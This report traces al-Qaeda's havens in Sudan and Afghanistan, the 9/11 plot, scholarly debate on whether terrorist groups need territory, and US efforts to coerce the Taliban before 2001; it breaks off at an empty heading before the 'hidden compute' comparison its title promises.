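# Denying terrorists a safe haven by force: Afghanistan since 2001, and what carries over to hidden compute

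## Al-Qaeda's base in Afghanistan before 2001

Al-Qaeda is a militant Islamist organisation founded in 1988 by Osama bin Laden, a member of a rich Saudi family, and the Palestinian cleric Abdullah Azzam. They had helped bring Arab volunteers to Afghanistan to fight the Soviet occupation, and as Soviet forces prepared to leave, they wanted to keep their organisation alive for wars elsewhere. The Taliban are a separate Afghan movement, whereas al-Qaeda was mostly Arab. They had a harsh version of Islamic law and a power base in the southern city of Kandahar. They took Kabul in September 1996 and ruled most of the country until late 2001, protecting al-Qaeda while it trained and planned there. On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. The United States and its allies overthrew the Taliban within three months,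 then stayed for twenty years, in large part to stop al-Qaeda from regaining its base. The Taliban returned to power in August 2021.

A safe haven, or sanctuary, is territory where an armed group can train, plan, raise money and rest with little fear of arrest or attack. The host is the government or other authority that controls the territory, whether it helps the group, tolerates it or cannot stop it. Denial by force means using the military to remove a haven or make it unusable, rather than relying on bargaining, sanctions or policing.

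### From Sudan to Kandahar

Before the Taliban hosted him, bin Laden ran al-Qaeda from Sudan, starting in 1991. The Islamist politician Hassan al-Turabi had offered to let him use the country for business and for preparing jihad if he built roads and helped in the war in the south. Outside pressure ended the arrangement. In June 1995, Egyptian militants whom Sudan had sheltered tried to kill President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt. Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, and in April 1996 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Sudan offered to expel bin Laden to Saudi Arabia, which refused to take him. On 19 May 1996, he flew to Jalalabad, in eastern Afghanistan.

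Bin Laden was weak when he arrived in Afghanistan. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan American panel that investigated the attacks, reported in 2004 that the Sudanese government had cancelled the registration of his main businesses and, by one detainee's account, seized everything he owned in Sudan. His military chief drowned in a ferry accident on Lake Victoria a few days after the move, and many followers took the opportunity to leave al-Qaeda. The Taliban were not his obvious patrons at first, since a council of local leaders still ran Jalalabad and he kept up contacts with Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, one of the Taliban's most determined enemies. He cemented his ties with the Taliban only after they had captured both Jalalabad and Kabul in September 1996.

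The 9/11 Commission thought it unlikely that bin Laden could have returned to Afghanistan if Pakistan had disapproved. Pakistan's army wanted a friendly government in Afghanistan to provide what officers called "strategic depth", and it wanted trained militants for Kashmir, the territory Pakistan disputes with India. Pakistani intelligence officers reportedly introduced bin Laden to Taliban leaders in Kandahar, apparently hoping that he would expand the camps near Khost, close to the Pakistani border, and open them to Kashmiri fighters.

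### What the Taliban and al-Qaeda gave each other

Al-Qaeda paid the Taliban for its haven in Afghanistan. Bin Laden gave them roughly $10 million to $20 million a year, according to *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. The CIA put al-Qaeda's total annual spending at about $30 million, so between a third and two thirds of it went to the Taliban. Nearly all of this money came from donors, most of them in Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states. Bin Laden had received about $1 million a year from his family until 1994, not the $300 million inheritance that American officials had long believed he was living off. He left Sudan with practically nothing, and for a while after he arrived in Afghanistan he depended on the Taliban for support.

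Some al-Qaeda men also fought in the Taliban's civil war against the Northern Alliance, a coalition of Afghan factions still resisting the Taliban. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, who later organised the bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole, served with Taliban forces at the front. A Yemeni known as Khallad lost part of a leg in a battle with the Alliance and then volunteered for a suicide mission.

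In return, al-Qaeda could mostly operate without interference. Its members moved freely around the country and crossed the border without visas or immigration checks. They bought and imported vehicles and weapons, drove with Ministry of Defence licence plates, and used the state airline, Ariana, to bring in cash.

Bin Laden and the Taliban sometimes quarreled. Bin Laden promised to keep a low profile, but in March 1997 he gave CNN an inflammatory interview. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, promptly "invited" him to move to Kandahar, officially for his own safety; the 9/11 Commission thought it more likely that Omar wanted him where he would be easier to control. Other Taliban leaders objected to bin Laden's presence, but Omar stood by him. When relations were strained again in 1999, Iraqi officials reportedly offered bin Laden a haven in Iraq. He declined, apparently because he thought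 Afghanistan was the better place.

### Camps, guesthouses and recruits

The 9/11 Commission cited American intelligence estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps that bin Laden supported between 1996 and September 2001. The Independent's *Al-Qa'ida trained over 100,000 terrorists at Afghanistan bases, says US intelligence* gave a far higher range, 70,000 to 120,000, based on intelligence officials' testimony to a joint House and Senate inquiry. The two ranges may not count the same people. The lower one is safer to use because it at least covers a stated period and set of camps.

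Thousands of people trained in the camps, but no more than a few hundred seem to have become members of al-Qaeda. Many other Islamist groups used the same network of camps and guesthouses, and many trainees wanted to fight in Kashmir, Chechnya or Afghanistan itself. Al-Qaeda also used the network to recruit. Its instructors could watch many volunteers over weeks of training and indoctrination, and its leaders could then approach the few they thought worthy. Those who joined entered a hierarchy with fixed positions, tasks and salaries, and most swore personal loyalty to bin Laden.

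Besides providing weapons training, al-Qaeda ran a passport office at Kandahar airport, where staff altered passports, visas and identity cards. Volunteers handed in their passports before they went to the front, and al-Qaeda reused the passports of those who died. Yazid Sufaat, a US-educated member of the Southeast Asian group Jemaah Islamiah, spent several months of 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax for al-Qaeda in a laboratory he had helped to set up near the airport.

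In Sudan, al-Qaeda had mostly supplied money, training and weapons to allied groups. After it moved to Afghanistan, its own men carried out a major attack under bin Laden's direct supervision. On 7 August 1998 they drove truck bombs to the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. Preparation had begun while bin Laden was still living in Sudan. Operatives started watching targets in Nairobi in December 1993, and he reviewed their reports the following month. After American cruise missiles destroyed a camp near Khost in retaliation for the bombings, al-Qaeda opened a new one in 1999 at Mes Aynak, an abandoned copper mine near Kabul. The Taliban later gave it permission for another, al-Faruq, in Kandahar.

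### The September 11 plot, place by place

Much of what is public about the early stages of the 9/11 plot comes from interrogations of captured al-Qaeda members. The 9/11 Commission could submit questions but could not meet the interrogators or the prisoners, and it warned that the prisoners' statements were hard to assess. Reported conversations and motives are therefore more doubtful than visa applications and flights, which left records.

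The idea for the September 11 attacks came from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, an engineer raised in Kuwait who was working independently and had helped plan a failed plot to blow up airliners over the Pacific. In mid-1996 he met bin Laden at Tora Bora, a mountain refuge in eastern Afghanistan, and proposed training pilots to crash aircraft into buildings in the United States. Bin Laden said little in response. He approved the plan only in late 1998 or early 1999, and in March or April 1999 he called Mohammed to Kandahar to tell him.

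That spring bin Laden, Mohammed and the military chief Mohammed Atef met several times at a compound near Kandahar and drew up a first list of targets: the White House, the Capitol, the Pentagon and the World Trade Center. Bin Laden chose four men for the mission: Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two Saudis who already had American visas, and two Yemenis, Khallad and Abu Bara. In the autumn al-Qaeda picked the four for an advanced commando course at Mes Aynak that covered firearms, close combat, night operations and shooting from a motorcycle. Mohammed later told his interrogators that the course was not designed specifically for this plot.

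Mohamed Atta, Ramzi Binalshibh, Marwan al-Shehhi and Ziad Jarrah, four students from Hamburg, arrived in Kandahar at the end of 1999. Unlike the veteran fighters, they knew English and had lived in the West for years. Within weeks they had sworn loyalty to bin Laden, he had made Atta the leader of the operation, and Atef had told them to learn to fly. They had not yet met Mohammed. The "muscle" hijackers, whose job was to overpower crews and passengers, also trained in Afghanistan. According to American RadioWorks, their training covered hijacking technique, disarming air marshals and the use of knives and explosives. All nineteen hijackers had been through Afghan camps, according to a 9/11 Commission staff summary quoted in American RadioWorks' *New Details of the al Qaeda Plot*.

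Mohammed rented a safehouse in Karachi, Pakistan, with bin Laden's money. In December 1999, he spent a week or two there teaching Hazmi, Khallad and Abu Bara basic English, how to read airline timetables and phone books, and how to rent an apartment. They also practised on flight simulator games.

The four original recruits gathered in Kuala Lumpur around New Year 2000 and stayed in Sufaat's apartment. Saudis did not need a visa to enter Malaysia. The plan still included blowing up airliners over East Asia, so Khallad flew from Bangkok to Hong Kong and back with a box cutter in his toiletries kit to test security. A security officer opened the kit and let him through. Bin Laden dropped the Asian half of the plan a few months later because he thought it was too hard to coordinate.

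The 9/11 plotters from Hamburg became extremists in Germany, among friends from a local mosque and in a shared apartment, and the 9/11 Commission found no evidence of a link to al-Qaeda before late 1999. They had planned to fight the Russians in Chechnya, but a contact in Duisburg told them that the route was difficult and that they should train in Afghanistan first. After returning to Hamburg in early 2000, they shaved their beards, avoided known radicals and replaced passports that held Pakistani visas, and Atta emailed 31 American flight schools.

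**The United States.** Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles on 15 January 2000 and moved to San Diego about two weeks later, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms*. Atta, Shehhi and Jarrah got visas and learned to fly at American flight schools. Binalshibh, a Yemeni, applied for a visa four times without success because consular officers suspected he wanted to immigrate, so he helped from abroad. Hani Hanjour, the fourth pilot, practised on a Boeing 737 simulator in Arizona in early 2001.

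The September 11 operation cost between $400,000 and $500,000 over nearly two years. Scholars disagree about how much of it al-Qaeda could have carried out without a base in Afghanistan.

### What kind of haven it was

*Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* (Arsenault and Bacon, 2014) argues that people create and sustain havens, and that what matters most is whether the host wants the group gone and has the particular means to remove it. This was an objection to American strategy documents after 2001, which tended to describe havens as a product of "ungoverned" territory, a view that suggests the cure is more government. Arsenault and Bacon define a haven as a place where a group can carry out support activities, such as training, recruiting and fundraising, with limited fear of counterterrorist action. That definition excludes a city where a secret cell waits for orders, and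 also an area where the group regularly mounts attacks, because attacks bring the pressure that a haven is supposed to keep away.

They apply both tests to one group at a time, so a single country can contain several kinds of haven. Their main example is Pakistan in 2014.

| Type of haven | Host's will | Host's capability | Example in Pakistan | Remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enabled | Supports the group | Cannot evict it | Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, which attacks India | Aid tied to proof of a change in policy; targeted sanctions as a last resort |
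| Government-sponsored | Supports the group | Could evict it | The Afghan Taliban and their allies, the Haqqani network | International pressure, isolation and targeted sanctions; air strikes and regime change last |
| Contested | Opposes the group | Cannot evict it | Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), the Pakistani Taliban, which fights the Pakistani state | Help for the government or for local allies; narrow strikes as a last resort |

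Arsenault and Bacon classify Afghanistan before 2001 as a sponsored haven, along with Sudan and South Yemen. There is little dispute that its government was willing to host al-Qaeda. Officials within a government rarely all agree, so the test for willingness is based on whoever controls haven policy. In Afghanistan that was Mullah Omar, who continued to host Osama bin Laden despite his colleagues' objections.

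It is harder to judge whether the Taliban could have removed al-Qaeda. They could tell bin Laden where to live, and al-Qaeda waited for their permission before it opened al-Faruq. Yet they were still fighting a civil war with help from al-Qaeda's men and money, and al-Qaeda had a trained force of its own. Omar never ordered its removal, so nobody found out whether his men could have done it. Arsenault and Bacon argue that if a host supports a group but could not remove it, policy should treat the haven as enabled, since a change of mind by the host would not be enough to end it. In *Eliminating terrorist safe havens*, a shorter version of the argument, they point out that a government can let a haven form simply by ignoring it, whereas removing one usually takes a great deal of money, political capital and military effort.

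### Timeline, 1996–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1996 | Bin Laden moves from Sudan to Afghanistan |
| September 1996 | The Taliban take Kabul |
| August 1998 | Al-Qaeda bombs two American embassies in East Africa; the United States fires missiles at Afghan camps |
| Spring 1999 | Bin Laden tells Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in Kandahar that al-Qaeda will back his plan |
| October 1999 | The UN Security Council imposes sanctions on the Taliban over bin Laden |
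| October 2000 | Al-Qaeda bombs the USS Cole in Aden |
| 11 September 2001 | Al-Qaeda attacks New York and Washington |
| October–December 2001 | An American-led campaign overthrows the Taliban; bin Laden escapes |
| May 2011 | American forces kill bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan |
| February 2020 | The United States and the Taliban sign a withdrawal agreement in Doha |
| August 2021 | The Taliban retake Kabul and the last American troops leave |
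| July 2022 | An American drone kills Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, in Kabul |
| 2025–2026 | Pakistan bombs targets inside Afghanistan, accusing the Taliban of sheltering the TTP |

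## Judging whether a terrorist group needs territory

Attacking a host makes sense only if the group would be much less dangerous without its haven. This report calls that assumption the sanctuary hypothesis. Its strong form is that large attacks require a haven, and its weak form is that a haven only makes them more likely or deadlier. A single large attack by people without a haven would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to test because it requires comparing plots supported by a haven with similar plots that were not.

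The strong form is false unless "large" means very large. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, without shelter from any government or armed group. The strong form could still hold for attacks on the scale of September 11, but there has been only one, which isn't enough to show that a haven was necessary. It is more useful to debate the weak form and how much difference a haven makes.

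The 9/11 Commission supported its case for denying terrorists havens by listing what a complex, catastrophic attack seems to require. Planners need time and space for competent staff work, and a command structure that can make decisions and bring together people, money and materials. They need somewhere to recruit and train operatives, and enough time to judge which of them to trust. They also need a network for moving people and funds, reliable communications, a chance to test the plan and, for some weapons, special materials. The list is sensible, but the Commission drew it up after studying one group, and several of these needs can be met in an apartment.

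### Plots with and without foreign training

Comparing plots gives better evidence for the weak form. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013), Hegghammer assembled 106 jihadist attacks and plots in North America, Western Europe and Australia between 1990 and 2010. He took them from other scholars' lists, keeping those that involved violence on Western soil and were reasonably well documented. He then searched open sources to find which of the 401 participants had already trained or fought outside the West. At least 107 had, and he calls them veterans.

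| | Plots | Carried out | Killed someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one veteran | 49 | 14 (29%) | 8 (16%) |
| No known veteran | 57 | 10 (18%) | 4 (7%) |

A plot with a veteran was about one and a half times as likely to be carried out as one without, and twice as likely to kill. Hegghammer also cites Marc Sageman's study of 60 plots between 1993 and 2008, which found that having a veteran doubled the chance that a plot would be carried out.

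The numbers are small, though. If two of the eight fatal plots with veterans had turned out to involve no veterans, the rates would have been about 13% and 10%. Police informants may also have widened the gap. Hegghammer notes that American informants sometimes encouraged a plot or supplied weapons for it, and that another study judged the authorities to have essentially created or greatly helped along 24 of 50 American cases. A plot that the police control will not be carried out, so if most of these had no veteran, they lowered the rate for plots without veterans. People who go abroad to fight may also be more determined to begin with.

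"Veteran" is also a loose stand-in for "haven". It covers any training or fighting outside the West, including in war zones like Chechnya and Iraq, which Arsenault and Bacon would not call havens. The table also records only whether an attack killed anyone, so an attack that killed one person counts the same as one that killed hundreds.

Hegghammer estimated that about 945 people had left the West to fight or train, so no more than one in nine came back to attack. His findings about motives may matter more than the rates. At least 45 of the 107 veterans seem to have left to join a war abroad, with no plan to attack at home. He suggests that many of those who changed their minds went through what he calls enlistment, in which a recruit ends up in a camp run by a group with international plans, makes friends there, grows loyal to the leaders and agrees when they ask him to volunteer. This happened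 to the Hamburg students, who had wanted to fight in Chechnya, and to Najibullah Zazi, who set out to join the Taliban and returned with a plan to bomb the New York subway. If enlistment is common, closing a haven would not only interrupt weapons training but also cut the organisation off from volunteers who had come to fight in a different war.

### Apartments, hotel rooms and flight schools

Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorist center, made a well-known case against the hypothesis in the Washington Post in 2009, while the Obama administration was debating whether to expand the war. In the article, reprinted as *The changing reality of havens for terrorist groups* in the Bangor Daily News (2010), he pointed out that the most important preparations for September 11 took place in German apartments, Spanish hotel rooms and American flight schools. He wrote that a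 group with a haven will use it for basic training, but that even very deadly attacks take few recruits. He also thought that al-Qaeda had come to inspire other militants more than command them, and it hardly needs land to inspire them.

Pillar conceded that a haven in Afghanistan would be of some use to terrorists. But he doubted that preventing one would reduce the threat to the United States enough to justify the lives lost and money spent, and to make up for any terrorism the occupation itself provoked.

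His list of places is less persuasive. The hijackers did much of their preparation in the West, but the work that took the most time was not necessarily the hardest to replace. Flight schools sold lessons to people who could get a visa and pay. The Hamburg students joined al-Qaeda only after reaching Afghanistan, where bin Laden recruited them for the attack. How much Afghanistan mattered to the plot depends on whether al-Qaeda could have done the same thing somewhere else.

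Davis (2020), in *Debunking the safe haven myth*, calls Afghanistan incidental to the planning of the September 11 attacks and argues that the planning could have happened in Sudan had bin Laden stayed there. But Sudan was also a haven, so the example suggests that one haven can replace another, not that a group can manage without one. If a group under pressure in one place can easily move its people and activities to another (displacement), removing one haven achieves little even when the weak form of the claim is true. Pillar also made this point, noting that terrorists could choose among several unstable countries and that American forces could not secure them all.

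Not every unstable country can serve as a safe haven, so a group that loses one has fewer substitutes than the number of weak states would suggest. *Why Terrorists Do Not Need Territory*, an essay sympathetic to Pillar, describes al-Qaeda's difficulties in Somalia in the 1990s. Its men paid extortion money to bandits, depended on the whims of warlords, and complained about the water, communications and food. The essay quotes a 2006 West Point study that found Afghanistan useful to al-Qaeda because a sovereign state protected the group there.

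Pillar was writing about attacks on distant countries, while much of the research that seems to contradict him is about local insurgencies. START's *Persistence of safe havens will increase VEO activity* (2012), a review by a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, rated the evidence for the claim in its title as mixed but more for than against. ("VEO" means violent extremist organisation.) One study it relied on found more insurgent activity in the Afghan provinces that border Pakistan, and another found that the PKK, a Kurdish group fighting Turkey, was less active when it had less support from its base in Iraq. An insurgent army needs somewhere to retreat to and resupply, but a team of hijackers on another continent may not.

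### Counting where the plotters lived

In January 2015, Zenko and Wolf published *Challenging the Terrorist Safe Haven Myth* at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They examined the 63 most recent jihadist plots or attacks against the American homeland. According to *Why Terrorists Do Not Need Territory*, half of the perpetrators were based in the United States and around 20% in Britain. Zenko and Wolf concluded that a hotel room in Hoboken, New Jersey, could serve terrorists as well as a hut in Helmand, a province in southern Afghanistan.

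Counting plots ignores their severity. Zenko and Wolf counted 17 people killed by jihadists inside the United States in the thirteen years after September 11. If September 11 were added to their list as a 64th plot, the share of plots run from a haven would rise by less than two percentage points, but that one plot would account for more than 99% of the deaths. Havens look marginal when plots are counted and responsible for nearly all the deaths when deaths are counted, but a single event determines the second result, so neither count tests the hypothesis.

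Thirteen years is also a short time to look for a rare event. If a haven produced an attack on the scale of September 11 at random, once every twenty years on average, a thirteen-year list would contain no such attack about half the time. A list full of small domestic plots would therefore be unsurprising whether or not the haven was dangerous.

A terrorist "based in" London or Denver may have trained in Pakistan. Hegghammer reports that British authorities said in 2008 they could trace to Pakistan three quarters of the plots in Britain since 2001, so the perpetrators based in Britain are poor evidence that havens do not matter. Zenko and Wolf did collect information on foreign travel and training, which tests the hypothesis more directly than where perpetrators lived. They also counted Americans killed by terrorism according to the country where they died, so deaths from an attack planned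 in Kandahar and carried out in New York are counted under the United States.

The sources also bias the list. Zenko and Wolf started from the Congressional Research Service's *American Jihadist Terrorism*, which counts "homegrown" plots, meaning those by citizens, permanent residents or visitors who became radical largely inside the United States. That excludes teams recruited and sent from abroad. They filled gaps with a list from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to Carafano (2015), in *Islamist Plots Are On The Rise*, Heritage's researchers worked from American court and government records. A plot that an FBI informant encouraged in New Jersey would almost certainly reach an American court, while one that ended when a missile killed its organiser in Pakistan might never do so.

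Finally, the United States was fighting al-Qaeda abroad in every year on the list. Poplin (2015), in *Safe Havens Still Matter*, made this argument at Lawfare, a national security law website, two days after Zenko and Wolf's article. He borrowed a distinction between attacks that a group directs, attacks by networks of returned fighters, and attacks by people the group has merely inspired. He argued that havens help most with directed attacks, and that these had been rare since 2001 because Western forces kept the groups under pressure while police got better at breaking up plots. He also accused Zenko and Wolf of attacking a straw man, since he knew of no serious analyst who thought the Afghan haven alone had caused September 11.

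Poplin is right that a quiet period under pressure cannot show that havens are harmless, but it cannot show that the pressure worked either. If directed attacks are rare, Poplin can credit the campaign abroad, Pillar can say that havens never mattered much, and a police chief can credit the police. Poplin's point about propaganda is weaker. He notes that people who act alone often draw on videos and magazines made in havens, but a group needs very little territory to make a video.

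A group that held territory before it came under much pressure can help separate these explanations. The Islamic State, a rival that broke away from al-Qaeda, conquered large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2013 and 2014. It used them to train recruits and build a department for foreign operations, according to an article in ThePrint, and several of the men who attacked Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 had fought and trained in Syria. That favours the weak form, at least for Europe. In the United States, by contrast, no foreign group had directed a deadly attack between September 11 and 2017, and none of the perpetrators of the eleven lethal jihadist attacks in that period had trained with one, according to *Jihadist Terrorism 16 Years After 9/11* (2017). The threat a haven poses to a particular country may depend on distance and border controls.

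The group's aims may also matter, because a haven matters to a distant country only if the group inside it wants to attack that country. Hochberg (2015), in *What's in a Safe Haven?*, rejected the comparison between a safe haven and Hoboken because the American government is willing and able to arrest terrorists in New Jersey, so a cell there can never relax. But he also pointed out that most of the groups sheltering in Pakistan were fighting in Afghanistan, Kashmir or Pakistan itself and posed almost no threat to the American homeland.

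### When a haven endangers the group

Arsenault and Bacon argue that havens help terrorist groups last longer. But in *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012), the political scientist David Carter found that groups whose state sponsors gave them a haven ran a higher risk that the state they were attacking would destroy them by force. He combined data on several hundred terrorist groups and how they ended with data on which had state sponsors and what kind of help they received.

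Carter attributes the effect to how much a host learns about a group living on its soil. If the target state threatens the host, the host can protect itself by handing over that information. A haven therefore gives the target state both a host to coerce and a place to attack, which a group scattered across foreign cities does not. Part of the effect may instead arise because the groups that find a willing host are also the ones their enemies are most determined to destroy.

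Al-Qaeda fits this only in part. It lost its Afghan base within three months of attacking the United States, but the group survived, and Mullah Omar never traded it away. Carter's result also concerns how groups end, whereas the sanctuary hypothesis concerns what they can do while they exist, so a haven could make a group deadlier and also shorten its existence.

### Sanctuary among people

All of this treats a haven as a place. *Deconstructing Political Orthodoxies on Insurgent and Terrorist Sanctuaries* (Innes, 2008) argues that American policy put too much weight on physical territory, from mountain caves to whole states, and that sanctuary also has human and cognitive dimensions. Terrorists have hidden in big cities, built refuges online, and flocked to battlefields where they were not safe.

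The Hamburg students, for example, became extremists among friends in Germany, and no air strike in Afghanistan would have reached that circle. But a camp can strengthen this kind of shelter by isolating people in a way that is hard to reproduce in a city apartment. Hegghammer suggests that a recruit in a camp hears only the clerics and fellow fighters his hosts have chosen, whereas at home his family or the local mosque might make him doubt.

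Defining "sanctuary" as any place or relationship in which a terrorist feels secure is too broad, because every group then has one and the hypothesis cannot be wrong. Poplin made a similar complaint about Hoboken, that it is easy to say havens don't matter if everywhere counts as one. Innes's objection is more useful as a warning that destroying a camp may leave the human part of a sanctuary intact.

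### Testing each function separately

A terrorist group does several things in a haven, and they need different amounts of ground, so whether the group needs a haven is too broad a question to answer. A better test is to ask of each activity whether the group could do it in a city with working police and, if not, how much space it needs and for how long.

| Function | Possible in a city with working police? | Ground needed |
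|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes for skills that schools sell, such as flying; hardly for shooting and explosives in groups | A compound for dozens of people, camps for thousands |
| Planning | Yes | A room |
| Command | Only while the leaders stay hidden | A few houses |
| Money | Yes if it comes from donors, no if it comes from taxing a population | None for donations, populated territory for taxes |
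| Weapons development | Bombs, for a short time; longer projects risk a search | One building, undisturbed for months |

Training needs more territory than a group's other activities, but how much depends on how many people the group wants to train. Al-Qaeda accepted as members only a small fraction of the thousands who passed through the Afghan camps, and nineteen hijackers could have trained in a single compound. The larger network of camps gave al-Qaeda a wide choice of recruits and supplied fighters for the Taliban's civil war. Destroying the big camps would severely reduce both, but might barely slow a team that al-Qaeda had already picked.

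To plan and direct attacks, a terrorist group's leaders need protection more than they need territory. *The link between 'ungoverned spaces' and terrorism*, a paper from August 2014, reports more concern about safe houses in Yemen or Pakistan than about large territories. It argues that terrorists work best with telephones, the internet, ways to move money and access to international airports, which are easier to find in a functioning country than in a desert. The leaders still need a host that will not arrest them, or neighbours who will not report them. Driving a group off most of its land therefore does little to disrupt its command if a few households will still shelter its leaders.

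Al-Qaeda's haven cost it money. Gulf donors supplied most of its funds, and the Taliban took a large share of them. Losing the haven would not have stopped the donations, and might even have saved al-Qaeda what it gave the Taliban. The Islamic State, by contrast, paid for its army partly with resources from the territory it held, so it lost income when it lost ground.

The area a terrorist group controls is a poor measure of its ability to develop weapons. Terrorists have set up bomb factories in Western countries, but *The link between 'ungoverned spaces' and terrorism* notes that these do not last as long as they would in a weak state. Yazid Sufaat's anthrax work near Kandahar airport took months and needed equipment, so he needed a place that nobody would search, but he did not need much room. A laboratory like his could fit in one building and would be harder to spot from the air than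 a camp with a firing range, so a group could keep it even after losing nearly all of its territory.

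## Pressing the Taliban to give up al-Qaeda, then overthrowing them

From early 1998 until September 2001, the United States tried to get the Taliban to give up bin Laden without a war. Coercing a host means threatening or hurting it until it stops sheltering a group. This tends to work when the host can comply, expects to be worse off if it refuses, and believes that the threat is real and that the pressure will end if it gives in. A host with a patron who covers its losses can hold out much longer.

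Sudan gave in to this kind of pressure in 1996. Its officials asked the Americans that February how they could get the pressure eased, and they could easily expel bin Laden, who was a guest. But American officials never asked Sudan to hand him over. They had no indictment against him, and according to *Diplomacy*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, two senior White House officials thought Sudan would never have delivered him to a hostile country anyway. The pressure got him out of Sudan, but he moved to a better haven.

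### Requests through Saudi Arabia and Pakistan

In April 1998 Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the UN, flew to Kabul and asked the Taliban to give up bin Laden. They answered that he was no threat to the United States. Meanwhile the CIA was planning for Afghan tribesmen working with the agency to kidnap bin Laden in a night raid on Tarnak Farms, his walled compound of about 80 buildings near Kandahar airport. CIA officers put the chance of success at 30% to 40%, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*. George Tenet, the CIA's director, said he cancelled the raid in late May on the advice of his senior operations officers.

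Saudi Arabia offered an alternative. It was one of only three governments that recognised the Taliban, along with Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. That summer its intelligence chief, Prince Turki bin Faisal, visited Mullah Omar and used threats and possibly bribes to get a promise that the Taliban would expel bin Laden to stand trial in the United States or elsewhere. In September Omar broke the promise, and he and Turki shouted at each other in Kandahar. The Saudis recalled their diplomats, expelled the Taliban's representatives and cut off official aid, though Omar still received al-Qaeda's payments. The Saudis stopped short of a complete break because Iran seemed close to attacking the Taliban and they did not want to encourage it.

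Pakistan had far more leverage. It gave the Taliban military help and controlled their oil supplies and their imports through the port of Karachi. In June 1999 President Clinton suggested that Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif use the oil and the port to make the Taliban expel bin Laden. Sharif's government offered to try to capture him instead, and the Americans agreed to help train a Pakistani commando team, though their own counterterrorism officials doubted every part of the plan. General Pervez Musharraf overthrew Sharif that October and had no interest in the team. He urged Omar to get rid of bin Laden, but Pakistan never threatened to stop its aid, so the Taliban lost nothing by refusing.

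The United States could have pushed Pakistan harder, but after Pakistan and India both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American officials worried more about a war between them than about bin Laden. Existing sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme also left the United States with little to offer or threaten. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, thought the only remaining sanctions would have bankrupted a nuclear-armed country with many Islamic radicals.

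### Missiles and sanctions

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after the embassy bombings, American ships fired cruise missiles at camps near Khost, where the CIA expected bin Laden to meet other terrorist leaders. Other missiles hit a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the CIA linked to nerve gas, though no independent evidence of that link has emerged. The strikes in Afghanistan were meant to kill bin Laden and his lieutenants. They killed 20 to 30 people but, Tenet later estimated, probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. The Taliban lost little, because the missiles hit the camps and not their army. The US government also warned the Taliban that it would hold them directly responsible for any further attack by bin Laden's network.

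Two days later Omar told a State Department official that the strikes were counterproductive but that he was open to talking about bin Laden. Any fear the strikes caused had passed by the next month, when he turned Turki down. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, wanted to keep hitting the camps until the Taliban gave in. Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, the country's senior military officer, thought the camps too primitive to be worth expensive missiles, and others feared that another miss would make bin Laden a hero. Davis argues that the United States lacked the will more than the means, since the CIA located bin Laden at a desert hunting camp in February 1999 and around Kandahar that May, and officials held back both times.

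In October 1999, the UN Security Council demanded in resolution 1267 that the Taliban turn bin Laden over to a country where he would face justice. When they did not, sanctions required states to ground the Taliban's aircraft and freeze their funds. Resolution 1333 added an arms embargo in December 2000. The 9/11 Commission found no visible effect from either resolution. Omar cared little about trade with the outside world and refused to meet non-Muslims. Pakistan kept sending military aid, and in April 2001 State Department officials concluded that it was not concerned about complying with the sanctions.

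On 10 September 2001, US officials just below cabinet level agreed on a new plan. An envoy would offer the Taliban a last chance to expel al-Qaeda. If they refused, the United States would increase diplomatic pressure and covertly encourage Afghan opponents of the Taliban to attack al-Qaeda's bases. If that failed, it would try to overthrow the regime. The officials expected the plan to take about three years.

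### The ultimatum, and whether Omar might have yielded

On 20 September, President Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over every al-Qaeda leader in the country, permanently close every training camp, give the United States access to check, and free the foreigners they had jailed. He ruled out negotiation and said that if the Taliban refused, they would "share in" al-Qaeda's fate. They would now lose their government if they refused, and Pakistan, their main patron, had agreed to help the Americans.

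The Taliban still refused. A council of clerics recommended asking bin Laden to leave voluntarily. Taliban officials asked for proof of his guilt, proposed trying him in an Islamic court and, a week into the bombing, offered to discuss sending him to a third country if the bombing stopped. Bush rejected this, saying there was no need to discuss bin Laden's guilt.

Omar's promise to Turki and his message after the missile strikes are evidence that he might have given bin Laden up. American intelligence also picked up arguments among the Taliban over whether bin Laden could stay, and bin Laden reportedly considered moving for a time. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, Omar apparently opposed the September 11 attacks before they happened because he feared American retaliation and damage to his ties with Pakistan. In *An Enemy We Created* (2012), Alex Strick van Linschoten and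 Felix Kuehn argue that outsiders exaggerated how close the Taliban and al-Qaeda were.

But Omar kept bin Laden every time he had to choose. The Taliban's council of ministers voted unanimously at the end of 1999 to stand by bin Laden, and Omar executed some subordinates who objected to his policy. Robert Grenier, then the CIA's station chief in Islamabad, later wrote that he met one of Omar's senior commanders twice after September 11 and suggested that the commander seize bin Laden or overthrow Omar. The commander listened to these suggestions but did neither.

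Before September 2001 nobody had credibly threatened Omar's rule, so his earlier refusals are weak evidence of how he would have answered such a threat. When the threat came, he had less than three weeks to respond, and giving up bin Laden alone would not have met Bush's terms. Omar probably would never have handed bin Laden to the Americans. He might have let bin Laden go to another Muslim country, but unless that country then arrested him, the result would have been much the same as when Sudan expelled him in 1996.

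### The legal case for force

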